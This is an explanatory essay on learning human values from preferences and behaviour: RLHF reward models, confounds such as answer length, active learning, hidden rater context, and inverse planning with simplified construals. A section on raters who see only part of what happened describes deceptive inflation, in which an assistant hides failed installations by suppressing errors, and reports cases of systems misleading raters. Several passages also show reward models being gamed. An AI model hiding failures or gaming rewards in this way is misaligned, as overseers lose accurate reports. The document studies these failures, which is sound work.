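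The reward model then takes the raters' place. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). During this last stage, the reward model has to score answers unlike any that the raters compared. The chatbot also learns to give whatever answers score highest, including those that score highly by mistake. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but Lang and colleagues explain that these methods still maximise a reward implicit in people's choices, so they have the same weaknesses.

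### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Comparisons are one case of what Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice. Their account also covers demonstrations, corrections, written reward functions and many other ways a person might guide a robot. In each case, an engineer specifies the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour each option stands for. The noisy-choice rule then links the person's choice to the reward.

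Suppose a woman pushes a moving robot arm 5 centimetres lower. The robot treats this as a choice among all the pushes she could have given, each of which stands for a path that bends smoothly through the arm's new position. It infers that a path 5 centimetres lower is about the best available. But if she is sitting down and can't push any further, she may want the arm 20 centimetres lower. The same push can therefore lead to different conclusions, depending on which pushes the robot assumes she could have given.

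Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people praised or punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, so praise may not be equivalent to a fixed unit of reward. They therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the behaviour the person expected over what the robot did. The robot may never have seen the expected behaviour, so somebody has to guess what it is.

Even the kind of feedback a person gives can be evidence of her preferences. If she switches a robot off when she could have corrected it by hand, the problem was probably serious. But she may not have known that it accepted corrections, in which case she wasn't choosing between the two.

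Comparisons avoid this guesswork about the options, but somebody still has to choose which two to show.

### When accuracy and length fit equally well

Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers, and in every pair one answer is a point more accurate than the other and also 100 words longer. The raters choose the longer, more accurate answer all ten times. One possible reward model gives 3 units for each point of accuracy and ignores length. Another gives 3 units for every 100 words and ignores accuracy. Under either model, each choice has a probability of 95 per cent, and all ten choices together have a probability of about 62 per cent. The choices therefore don't change the relative odds of the two models, and neither would a thousand more pairs of the same kind.

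The reward model might well learn a mixture of the two rules. If it starts with no weight on either accuracy or length, training raises both weights together, perhaps to 1.5 units each, and the mixture predicts the ten choices as well as either rule alone. But adding 100 words is much easier for a chatbot than becoming a point more accurate, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers.

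An eleventh comparison, between a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one, can separate a preference for accuracy from a preference for length. The short answer has a 95 per cent chance of winning if the raters favour accuracy and a 5 per cent chance if they favour length. If they choose it, even odds between the two explanations become about 20 to 1 in favour of accuracy. But the designer has to suspect that length affected the earlier choices before writing this comparison. The ten winning answers may also have contained more commas or appeared more often in the morning, and there are too many such differences to test them all.

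*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same confusion in the game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and a trained player can mistake "run to the right" for "get the coin". The reward was correct throughout training, so a perfect reward model alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

### Letting the machine choose the question

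Active learning lets a system choose useful questions without an engineer first suspecting a particular problem, such as a reward model that favours long answers. The system keeps several hypotheses about the reward and asks the question it expects to help most in identifying the right one. The usual measure of this is expected information gain, which Jeon and colleagues also use to choose between kinds of feedback. In the environments they tried, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

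In the length example, another pair like the first ten has an expected gain of zero, because both hypotheses predict the same choice. Comparing the short, accurate answer with the long, inaccurate one has an expected gain of about 0.72 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to settle which hypothesis is right. The machine would pick that comparison without having been told that length was a distraction, and the rater's reply would supply that information. This is a good answer to the critics, though a limited one, because choosing the question doesn't require a judgement about what matters.

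Letting the machine write the pairs of answers that raters compare can also be efficient. Suppose 1,000 features had all varied together in the first ten pairs and exactly one of them explained the raters' choices. If the machine could write pairs that separated the features in any combination, each reliable reply would rule out half of the remaining features, and about ten replies would be enough to identify the right one.

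But active learning can only resolve disagreements between hypotheses the machine already has. If the raters were choosing answers that cited their sources, and none of the features represented citations, no question would test for that. The machine would gradually become confident in a wrong explanation, as the robot did with lava that looked like red sand. The machine would also have to be able to produce a short, accurate answer to show people. He and Dragan's robot was similarly limited to proposing environments its simulator could generate. Finally, the rater has to be able to tell which answer is accurate, or she may choose the long one because it looks thorough.

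### High test accuracy and bad behaviour

Tien and colleagues tested whether reward models rely on irrelevant correlates when the data are plentiful and the labels contain no errors. They used three simulated tasks with known true rewards: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. The researchers recorded 324 attempts of varying quality, used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

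| Task | Correct on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models nearly always predicted unseen comparisons correctly when these resembled their training data, but the robots trained on them still did badly. The fault lay in the learned rewards rather than the training program, because the rewards scored these robots above ones that did the task well. On the feeding task, the learned reward gave 277 to the robot trained on it and 124 to the robot that fed the patient properly.

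In almost every recorded attempt at the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The spoon's position minus the mouth's position, which could be negative, therefore predicted success about as well as the distance between them. The reward model learned to favour lower values of this difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and as far behind the patient's head as it could.

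Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot, which had learned to fold its arm and spin. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth was relevant, but the reward model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward. Leaving out a relevant feature did much more harm. When the reward model had no information about where the food was, success at feeding fell from 97 per cent to 4 per cent, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time with the same information missing, so the failure occurred because the reward model couldn't learn the goal of feeding without it.

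For scratching, even complete information and error-free labels weren't enough. A scratch involves touching the right place, moving along the skin and not pressing too hard. The reward model could detect each of these but failed to combine them. Performance improved greatly once the researchers supplied the concept themselves by adding a feature that registered whether the robot had scratched.

Tien and colleagues also tried adding new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten attempts by the latest robot, compared them with each other and with the old attempts, and continued training. The robots still performed badly, even though test accuracy stayed high. This is discouraging because the new comparisons included the bad behaviour. However, the researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it didn't fully test active learning because they didn't select comparisons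 for which different hypotheses predicted different answers. All of this work used small networks and simulated robots, so we can infer little about chatbots from the success rates. But it shows that a high score on held-back comparisons is poor evidence that a reward model has learned the right thing.

### Unrecorded differences between raters

Real raters disagree, and a reward model usually receives their comparisons without their names or circumstances. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and learns from their feedback whether to mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students.

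Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and prefer answers that skip the grant, which are worth 1 unit more to them. For the other 20 per cent, hearing about the grant is worth 20 units. Mentioning it brings an average benefit of 4 units per user, and skipping it brings 0.8. But eight comparisons in ten favour skipping it, so the reward model scores those answers higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The tea drinker's ten mornings produced the same gap, because the reward model treats disagreement between people as inconsistency in one person.

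Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the alternatives. This rule can rank an answer above one that most raters prefer. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two others rank them B, C, A. Three of the five prefer A to B, but A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, while B wins 70 per cent because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model will therefore rank B first, though it would have ranked A first without C. The three raters who like A could get their way by pretending to like B least, which would cut B's average to 40 per cent.

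When hidden differences affect all answers in the same random way, preference learning ranks the answers by their average value to people. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are, because the comparisons don't show how strongly each rater cares.

Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on a public set of comparisons in which half the raters had chosen the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one, and they left out of the data which instruction each rater had received. The share of the variation in scores that the answers account for, called r², was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. By this measure, nearly half the variation in the combined data came from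 something the data didn't include.

The range of scores also helped the reward model avoid favouring harmful answers. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of the prompts. A version that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13 per cent. It was only slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers, at 66 per cent compared with 68.

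A low r² shows that something is missing, but not what. The researchers recommend that designers read the answers with the widest ranges and work out the cause. The machine can therefore find where interpretation is needed, but in this method a person still does the interpreting.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong about what she is rating. Lang and colleagues imagine an assistant that installs software while a person reads its log. The assistant can run a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

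In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 6, no attempt is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know to fix it. The installation works half the time, so an honest attempt is worth 0.5 on average and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 0. If the rater thinks a silent log has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means no attempt, she values it at −0.6, and suppressing errors looks worth 2.7 to her. An assistant trained on her comparisons will learn to hide its errors, and would do so as long as she put that chance below about 83 per cent.

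Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the assistant looks better to the rater while making her overestimate it more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which a system puts effort into proving that it has done well. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that these are the only ways RLHF can go wrong if the same events always produce the same log. A system that raters wrongly judge to be ideal must show one or both problems when compared with a truly ideal system that raters judge to be less than ideal.

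Some of this has already happened in experiments. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which language models misled people who had too little time or skill to check answers and computer programs, so these people overrated the work.

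### Modelling what raters believe

If the learning algorithm accounted for the rater's belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could treat her approval as approval of grasping, not of hovering in front of the camera. Lang and colleagues tested this idea on four small software-installation problems with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four. Taking the rater's beliefs into account produced the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck.

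The remaining failure came from missing evidence. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so even someone who knew the rater's beliefs perfectly couldn't infer from her choices how she would value the two cases separately. When no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

A rater's beliefs about everything a computer might have done are hard to write down, so Lang and Forré describe them in terms of features, such as how correct she thinks an answer is. They model her rating as the sum of each feature's perceived strength multiplied by how much she likes that feature. They prove that her ratings reveal how she would value every possible outcome if each outcome's list of feature strengths can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the lists she believed she saw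 in the examples.

The length example fails this test. If the raters believed that every answer had equal amounts of accuracy and length, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), then no sum of multiples of these gives (1, 0), a short, accurate answer. Adding one example that they believe to be (1, 0) would be enough to pass the test. So the condition describes mathematically what the first ten comparisons lacked, provided that somebody knows which features to list.

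Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features people use. They point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", would fit any rater perfectly but be useless, because building it would require already knowing what the rater values. They propose taking features from a large pretrained AI model and hope that people's own features are simple combinations of these. If so, the machine wouldn't need the exact list. They prove that the approach would work under these conditions but haven't tested it on people, and whether such models share people's concepts is an empirical question.

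### Starting from named values

In another line of research, people name the relevant values first. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of value labels for one area of life. People compare pairs of options on each value separately, and a Bradley–Terry model uses these comparisons to learn a score for each value. The researchers call this score the value's grounding and assume that everyone in the society shares it. People also say which options they prefer overall, and the method uses these answers to estimate how much weight each person gives to each value.

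Suppose one train scores 3 for speed and 1 for comfort, while another scores 1 for speed and 2 for comfort. If the weights for speed and comfort add up to 1, a traveller who prefers the first train must give speed a weight of more than one third. Further choices narrow the range of possible weights.

The method sorts people into groups with similar weights instead of averaging everyone together. The goal is to represent each person well without creating groups that make nearly the same choices. This addresses the Pell Grant problem, as long as the record shows which choices came from the same person. The researchers applied it to real data on train journeys and compared the weights with people's stated reasons for travelling, such as shopping or business.

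In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues later extended the approach to sequences of decisions. They tested it on a simulated fire brigade and on drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. They note that the drivers' weights are harder to learn because the values are correlated, so a route that serves one value often serves another.

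Starting from labels makes the result easier to inspect. Someone can see that the system gives comfort too little weight, and can object. But labels don't remove the need for well-chosen comparisons. If raters answer "which is more accurate?" about the same ten pairs as before, they will pick the longer answer every time, and the machine may learn a score called "accuracy" that measures length. Someone also has to choose which values to label. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat this as a separate, earlier task, for which other researchers have used surveys, text analysis and conversations with the people affected.

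### Whether preferences can stand in for values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. They build on Zhi-Xuan's 2024 critique of the "preferentist paradigm". They object that values are complex and depend on culture, and that researchers risk reducing them to a series of binary choices. They also argue that treating alignment as maximising a utility function separates values from the lives of the people who hold them.

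An earlier review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), found a similar lack of clarity in 172 papers, whose definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow or missing. These reviews are good evidence that the field is careless about what it means by values, but they can't show that systems trained on preferences serve people badly, because that depends on how the systems behave.

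The critique is more persuasive about particular things that comparisons leave out, such as the reason for a choice. Two raters may reject the same joke, one because it is cruel and the other because it is old. Their recorded choices are identical, but they would disagree about a cruel joke that is original. Comparisons can also leave out cases where a person can't rank two options at all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention this possibility in their 2025 paper, but their raters can only prefer one option or call the two equal.

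Being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equal. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to become a nurse or a violinist. An extra £100 a year for nursing almost certainly wouldn't settle it, though it would if she valued the two careers equally. A Bradley–Terry model can represent her indecision only by giving the careers equal scores, so an adviser that always recommended the higher-scoring option would tell her to choose nursing for the extra £100.

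Defenders of preference learning can reasonably answer much of this. People often recognise a better answer without being able to name the value it serves, and a method that required a list of values first would lose those judgements. Comparisons are also cheap enough to collect in large numbers. And the raters who disliked the joke do have different preferences in Russell's broad sense, since they would choose differently if the new joke came up, but a real dataset doesn't reveal those differences, whether it has ten comparisons or ten thousand.

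Treating preferences as values is a simplification that works well for some tasks and poorly for others. It does little harm when people are choosing between two explanations of how to bleed a radiator, because they mostly want the same thing and can soon find out whether they got it. It works poorly when someone is choosing a career, because they may not know for years whether they chose well, and by then the choice will have changed what they care about.

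## Experiments on what people notice and how observers read them

A woman crossing her living room plans a route round the sofa without thinking about the bookshelf. She is planning with a simplified picture of the room, which cognitive scientists call a construal. An observer who assumes that she had the whole room in mind may misread her route. So it matters whether people plan with construals, and whether observers infer values better when they allow for them.

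### Planning with part of the picture

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people think about something only if it improves the plan enough to repay the effort:

value of a construal = reward from following the resulting plan − number of things considered

Suppose the woman loses 1 point for each step she takes and 1 point for each object she considers. If she ignores the sofa, she walks into it and takes 20 steps, so the empty construal is worth −20. If she considers the sofa, she needs only 12 steps, so that construal is worth −13. Adding the bookshelf doesn't change her route and lowers the value to −14. She plans in the simplified room, but the formula scores her plan in the real one, where the sofa is solid.

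To test this, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked people to rate, on an eight-point scale, how aware of each one they had been. People tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the formula, were worth considering. This was also true when the obstacles vanished before anyone could move, so that people had to plan the whole route in advance.

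People may misremember what they were aware of, so the researchers also tested participants' memory of the obstacles. They designed new mazes with some obstacles far from the best route that still affected which route was best. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The formula predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. Another version hid each obstacle until the person moved the mouse over it. People were more likely to uncover obstacles that scored higher on the formula, and they looked at them for longer.

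Some obstacles might be easier to remember whether or not people are planning, so Ho and colleagues also tested two groups who didn't have to plan a route. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along routes that earlier participants had taken. The formula still helped predict what the planners remembered after the researchers controlled for what these groups remembered. It was also the most or second most important predictor on every measure when tested against ten rival explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the route.

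This is strong evidence that what people notice depends on their purpose, at least in a maze. It also suggests that a machine that knows someone's goal can predict much of what she will take into account, which is encouraging for value learning. But the researchers supplied the goal here, and a machine trying to learn someone's values wouldn't know it. The researchers also used a computer to find the best construal by trying every combination of obstacles. Seven obstacles have 128 combinations, while thirty would have more than a billion. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals without trying them all.

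### Alice and the unlocked building

People also overlook things that matter. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman called Alice who wants a cup of coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, where she would have to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through another building, and she doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who knows about the way through, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she prefers fast food.

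Rane and colleagues' remedy is to infer her preference and her construal together:

P(R, C | route) ∝ P(route | R, C) × P(R, C)

R is her reward function and C is her picture of how the city works. P(R, C) is the probability the observer gave to each pair before seeing the route, and P(route | R, C) is the probability that someone with that reward function and that picture would take this route. Ordinary IRL assumes C is accurate and varies only R.

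Suppose the observer sees Alice make three trips. On Monday she is in a part of town with both bakeries and fast-food places on the street, and she goes to a bakery. On Tuesday and Wednesday the only bakery is in the courtyard, and she gets fast food. Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both, she picks her preferred kind 95 per cent of the time.

| Alice prefers | Knows the way through | Chance of these three trips |
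|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who is sure that Alice knows the way through compares only the rows marked "yes" and becomes 95 per cent confident that she prefers fast food. One who first treats all four rows as equally likely becomes 91 per cent confident that she prefers the bakery.

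The observer's conclusion depends mostly on Monday's trip. Without it, even the observer who considers all four rows would give only a 35 per cent chance that Alice prefers the bakery, because someone who sees no way into the courtyard gets fast food whatever she likes. The starting probabilities matter too. If the observer had started with only a 1 per cent chance that Alice didn't know the way through, the probability that she prefers the bakery would be 21 per cent after all three trips. Allowing for construals gives an observer more ways to explain the same behaviour, so it works only with varied evidence and a sensible estimate of how often people miss things.

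### Simulated walkers and human judges

Rane and colleagues built grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Dark blue blocks stood in the way, and some had light blue notches that walkers could pass through. The researchers simulated four walkers, one for each combination of favourite goal and whether the walker noticed notches, and recorded each of them in three mazes.

The hardest walker to interpret preferred pink but ignored the notches. She reached the pink goal in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. Ordinary IRL confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. For walkers who used the notches, the methods did about equally well. The test was easy in one respect, because the joint method had to infer only whether the walker understood notches and which goal she preferred. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings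 have countless more features and that a hand-written list of construals would not be enough there.

They then showed the same routes to 100 people. After watching each walker, participants said whether she had realised that she could walk through notches, and whether she preferred pink to yellow. For three of the walkers, 98 or 99 per cent of participants got the preference right. For the walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, 70 per cent did, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Ordinary IRL got this walker's preference wrong.

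Across the four walkers, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's conclusions and at 0.76 with ordinary IRL's. With only four walkers, this comparison is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that notches could be hard to see and that walkers might not be paying attention to them. So the study shows that people can use this explanation when given it, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

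The same mistake is easy to make outside a maze. Rane and colleagues give the example of people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. A machine that ignored this would conclude that they weren't interested.

### How much a wrong construal can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much performance a learner can lose by assuming that the person's picture of the world is accurate:

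performance gap ≤ γ × Rmax × mismatch / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and Rmax is the size of the largest reward for a single step. The mismatch measures how far the person's beliefs about an action's results can be from the truth. Suppose a door always opens, but she thinks it sticks one time in twenty. Her probabilities for "opens" and "sticks" are each wrong by 0.05, so the mismatch is 0.1.

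With a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, this mismatch gives a bound of 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9. Earning the maximum reward at every step would give a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the bound does not rule out losing nearly all the possible reward over a slight misunderstanding about a door. With a discount factor of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.2 out of a possible 2, because later steps count for much less.

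The simulated walker who ignored the notches is an example of the failure that the bound allows for. But the bound is too loose to show how bad Alice's case is. She is certain the building will stop her, when in fact it is certain to let her through, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible. This makes the bound 180, although two policies could differ by at most 20 even if rewards ranged from −1 to 1.

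### Drivers who ignore ice

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues assume that the observer knows what a driver wants, and try to infer what the driver tends to overlook. For example, someone who has driven for years in North Dakota probably watches for ice, while someone from southern California may not.

In their simulated road grid, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10 and hitting a parked car loses 100. Ice carries no penalty, but it makes the car slip sideways 40 per cent of the time. Each simulated driver forms a construal roughly as Ho and colleagues describe, with added biases towards or against noticing ice, cones and parked cars.

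The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 drives. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that drivers had good reason to notice parked cars whatever their bias. The bias therefore had less effect on how they drove, and an attention bias can't be inferred from behaviour it hardly ever affects.

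Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving over icy patches. The real driver crossed two patches between the cones about equally often. IRL's best explanation produced a more erratic driver, who largely avoided one of the patches and sometimes never reached the goal. IRL therefore gave the wrong reason for the inattentive driver's behaviour and also imitated it poorly.

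This failure depends on which reward functions were included in the IRL search. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, a function that rewarded whatever the driver did would fit the behaviour perfectly, but it would be useless on any other road. The result is therefore a good reason to model attention if the aim is an explanation that also works in new situations.

The researchers then used ten real traffic scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving car company Waymo. They simulated 215 drivers with different habits of watching other vehicles, and recovered those habits fairly reliably from about 12 minutes of driving each. Each simulated driver noticed only one other vehicle and kept the same construal for the whole drive. Banerjee and colleagues say that testing the method on human behaviour is an important next step, and suggest extending it to infer rewards and attention together.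 They also cite 2025 work by da Silva Castanheira and colleagues on how visual attention biases people's construals, an effect that a model of real drivers would probably have to include.

### How people work out what others like

People regularly infer preferences from much less than 12 minutes of evidence. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp gave 43 students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed which bag of sweets somebody had chosen and which they had turned down. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet, x.

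The researchers compared these rankings with a calculation that uses the noisy-choice rule to infer preferences from each choice. Suppose β is 1 and an ordinary sweet is worth 1. The chance that someone takes a single x over a bag of four other sweets is 5 per cent if they find x ordinary and 73 per cent if x is worth 5 to them. Seeing this choice therefore multiplies the odds that the person is fond of x by about 15. Seeing them take a bag of four that includes x over a bag with one other sweet multiplies the odds by only about 1.05, because almost anyone would do that.

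The calculation's rankings differed from the students' by 2.3 places on average. Ranking the choices by how surprising they were gave an average error of 7 places. A choice among four bags is fairly surprising, but it provides no evidence of a preference for x if every bag contains x. Ranking the choices by how likely someone who loved x would be to make them gave an average error of 17.8 places. That person would certainly take x if it were the only thing on offer, but everyone else would too, so the choice doesn't show a preference for x.

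Jern and colleagues point out that the conclusions change if the items are electric shocks. Choosing one shock over four is weak evidence that someone finds that shock tolerable, since nearly everyone would do the same. The observer has to know that people like sweets and dislike shocks before starting the calculation. In later experiments, reported in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (2017), Jern, Lucas and Kemp found that observers didn't expect people to choose perfectly, which gives some support to assuming noisy choices.

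Young children seem to reason similarly. In *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues analyse an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel take five red discs from a box of toys. Each child then had two chances to give Squirrel a toy he liked. On average, children gave him a red disc 0.96 times when the box contained only red discs, 1.29 times when half the toys were red discs, and 1.67 times when 18 per cent were. They treated his choice as better evidence that he liked red discs when other toys made up more of the box.

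A model based on the noisy-choice rule matched the children's choices well, with a correlation of 0.93. Its most obvious mistake was underestimating how often children would offer a red disc when the box held nothing else. Lucas and colleagues suggest that Squirrel was still choosing freely, and so was implicitly preferring the discs to things that weren't in the box. Adding one unseen option to the model raised the correlation to 0.95. This is a plausible case of observers considering an option nobody showed them, though the improvement is small and the researchers thought of the explanation after seeing the results.

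Observers also need to know how the value of one thing depends on what else a person has. Someone with a bicycle frame and two wheels has little use for a third wheel, while someone who has spent two days at the beach may still enjoy another. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum tested 480 adults on choices between bundles of goods. In one example, John prefers three days at the beach and four on a cruise to four at the beach and two on a cruise. Participants then advised him on his next holiday.

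People reached different conclusions from the same numbers when the goods were useful only in combination, like wheels and frames. They didn't clearly distinguish goods that can replace each other from goods that are best mixed, and simple rules of thumb predicted their answers about as well as the full calculation. The researchers had also told their model which goods go together, which would be much harder for a machine to work out from a list of purchases.

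### Sharing people's sense of similarity

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a machine learns values more easily if it groups actions as people do. In their example, a robot penalised for stealing sweets should become less willing to do other things that people consider similar, without having to try each one first.

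The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions. Some people rated how similar the actions were to each other. Others rated them for morality, compassion, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty, enjoyability, difficulty, and effects on popularity and social status. Each simple learning program received a table of similarities taken from one of 20 language models. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten available actions and received roughly the average human rating of that action as its reward. It practised on 25 actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

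Programs generally learned better when the similarities they used were closer to people's judgements. For morality, the closeness of this match correlated at 0.63 with the average rating of the actions the programs chose in the test. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers counted only similarities between practised and new actions, which a program needs to apply what it has learned. In a further experiment, gradually moving each language model's table of similarities towards people's judgements improved the results, which is more direct evidence that the match itself helped.

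The evidence that these programs learned more safely is mixed. Wynn and colleagues counted an action as bad if people rated it below 50 out of 100. In the test, better-matched programs tended to choose fewer bad actions for nine of the ten values. But during practice, they tended to choose slightly more for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. The researchers found that these programs chose more actions just under the cutoff but far fewer very bad ones. Avoiding very bad actions is a reasonable kind of safety, but a count of bad actions doesn't measure it.

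Difficulty was the exception in the test, because programs with more human-like similarities were no better at predicting how hard people found new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities for an average rating to be useful. They haven't tested this explanation, but it fits the other problems with averaging across different people.

As a control, the researchers replaced human similarity judgments with the length of each description. "Pick up illegal items at the post office" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party" differ in length by one character, so a program using length would avoid the second after being penalized for the first. They also tried rewarding programs for choosing longer descriptions, so that length would be the relevant feature.

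| Similarity based on | Reward | Average score in practice | Bad choices per 1,000 | Average score in test | Bad choices per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's judgements | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
| People's judgements | Length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

People's judgements of similarity were much better than the length measure for learning morality, but the length measure was better for practising the length task, so human-like similarity isn't an advantage in every task. The control is less convincing for new actions, where the length measure did slightly worse even at predicting length, and Wynn and colleagues found that its results depended heavily on which actions they had held back.

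These programs received people's ratings directly and never had to infer a value from behaviour. The experiments therefore show that shared concepts help a machine extend what it has been told, but whether they would help it understand Alice remains untested. When nine chatbots did the task themselves, the correlation between how human-like their similarity judgements were and the average morality of their chosen actions was only 0.1. Most of them chose almost no immoral actions, which left little room for improvement. The ratings came from English-speaking Americans and covered actions from a single dataset about justice.

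### When the machine lacks a feature

Rane and colleagues' observer knew something that Alice didn't. The reverse also happens, when a person responds to something the machine has no feature for. Suppose Alice takes the long way to the bakery because the short way smells of drains. A machine that represents only distance and locked doors might infer that she hadn't noticed the short way, and so keep suggesting it to her.

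Judging the similarity of streets more as people do would help the machine only if those judgements reflected the smell. Someone could instead teach it the missing feature, by labelling streets as more or less smelly, before it tried to infer how much Alice minded. Saying which streets are smellier is easier than saying what Alice values, and the labels could also help the machine learn what other people value. An added feature helped Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching robot, although the researchers wrote that feature themselves.

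Someone still has to notice that a feature is missing. One warning sign is behaviour that no available reward function explains well, as with the driver who ignored ice. But a poor fit doesn't show whether the person overlooked a feature or the machine's model lacks one. Banerjee and colleagues knew which it was because they had built the driver. With a real person, it would often be quicker to ask than to infer the answer from behaviour.

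### Whether the observer needs attention of its own

Like the IRD robot, the machines in these experiments had no needs, but some still correctly inferred what a person had or hadn't noticed. This is further evidence against Montemayor's requirement that a machine have needs, at least when there are few possible construals. Ho and colleagues' formula predicts what a person will notice from her goal and the effort of thinking, and a program can represent both without wanting anything or getting tired.

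Having attention of one's own doesn't prevent the mistake about Alice either. Ordinary IRL makes it by assuming that she sees the city as completely as the observer does, and people make similar assumptions about each other. Lucas and colleagues report that before about 18 months, children seem to think that everyone likes what they like. These children have needs of their own but haven't yet learned that other people's tastes differ.

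However, an observer's own tastes can be useful evidence. Lucas and colleagues describe a study in which children chose between hidden toys after two adults had reacted to them. The children preferred the toy favoured by the adult who had shared their tastes earlier. They did the same with books, but not when the researchers switched between very different categories, such as from food to television programmes. All the human observers in these experiments had needs and attention of their own, so the results can't show how much people rely on them, only that a machine can sometimes do without them.

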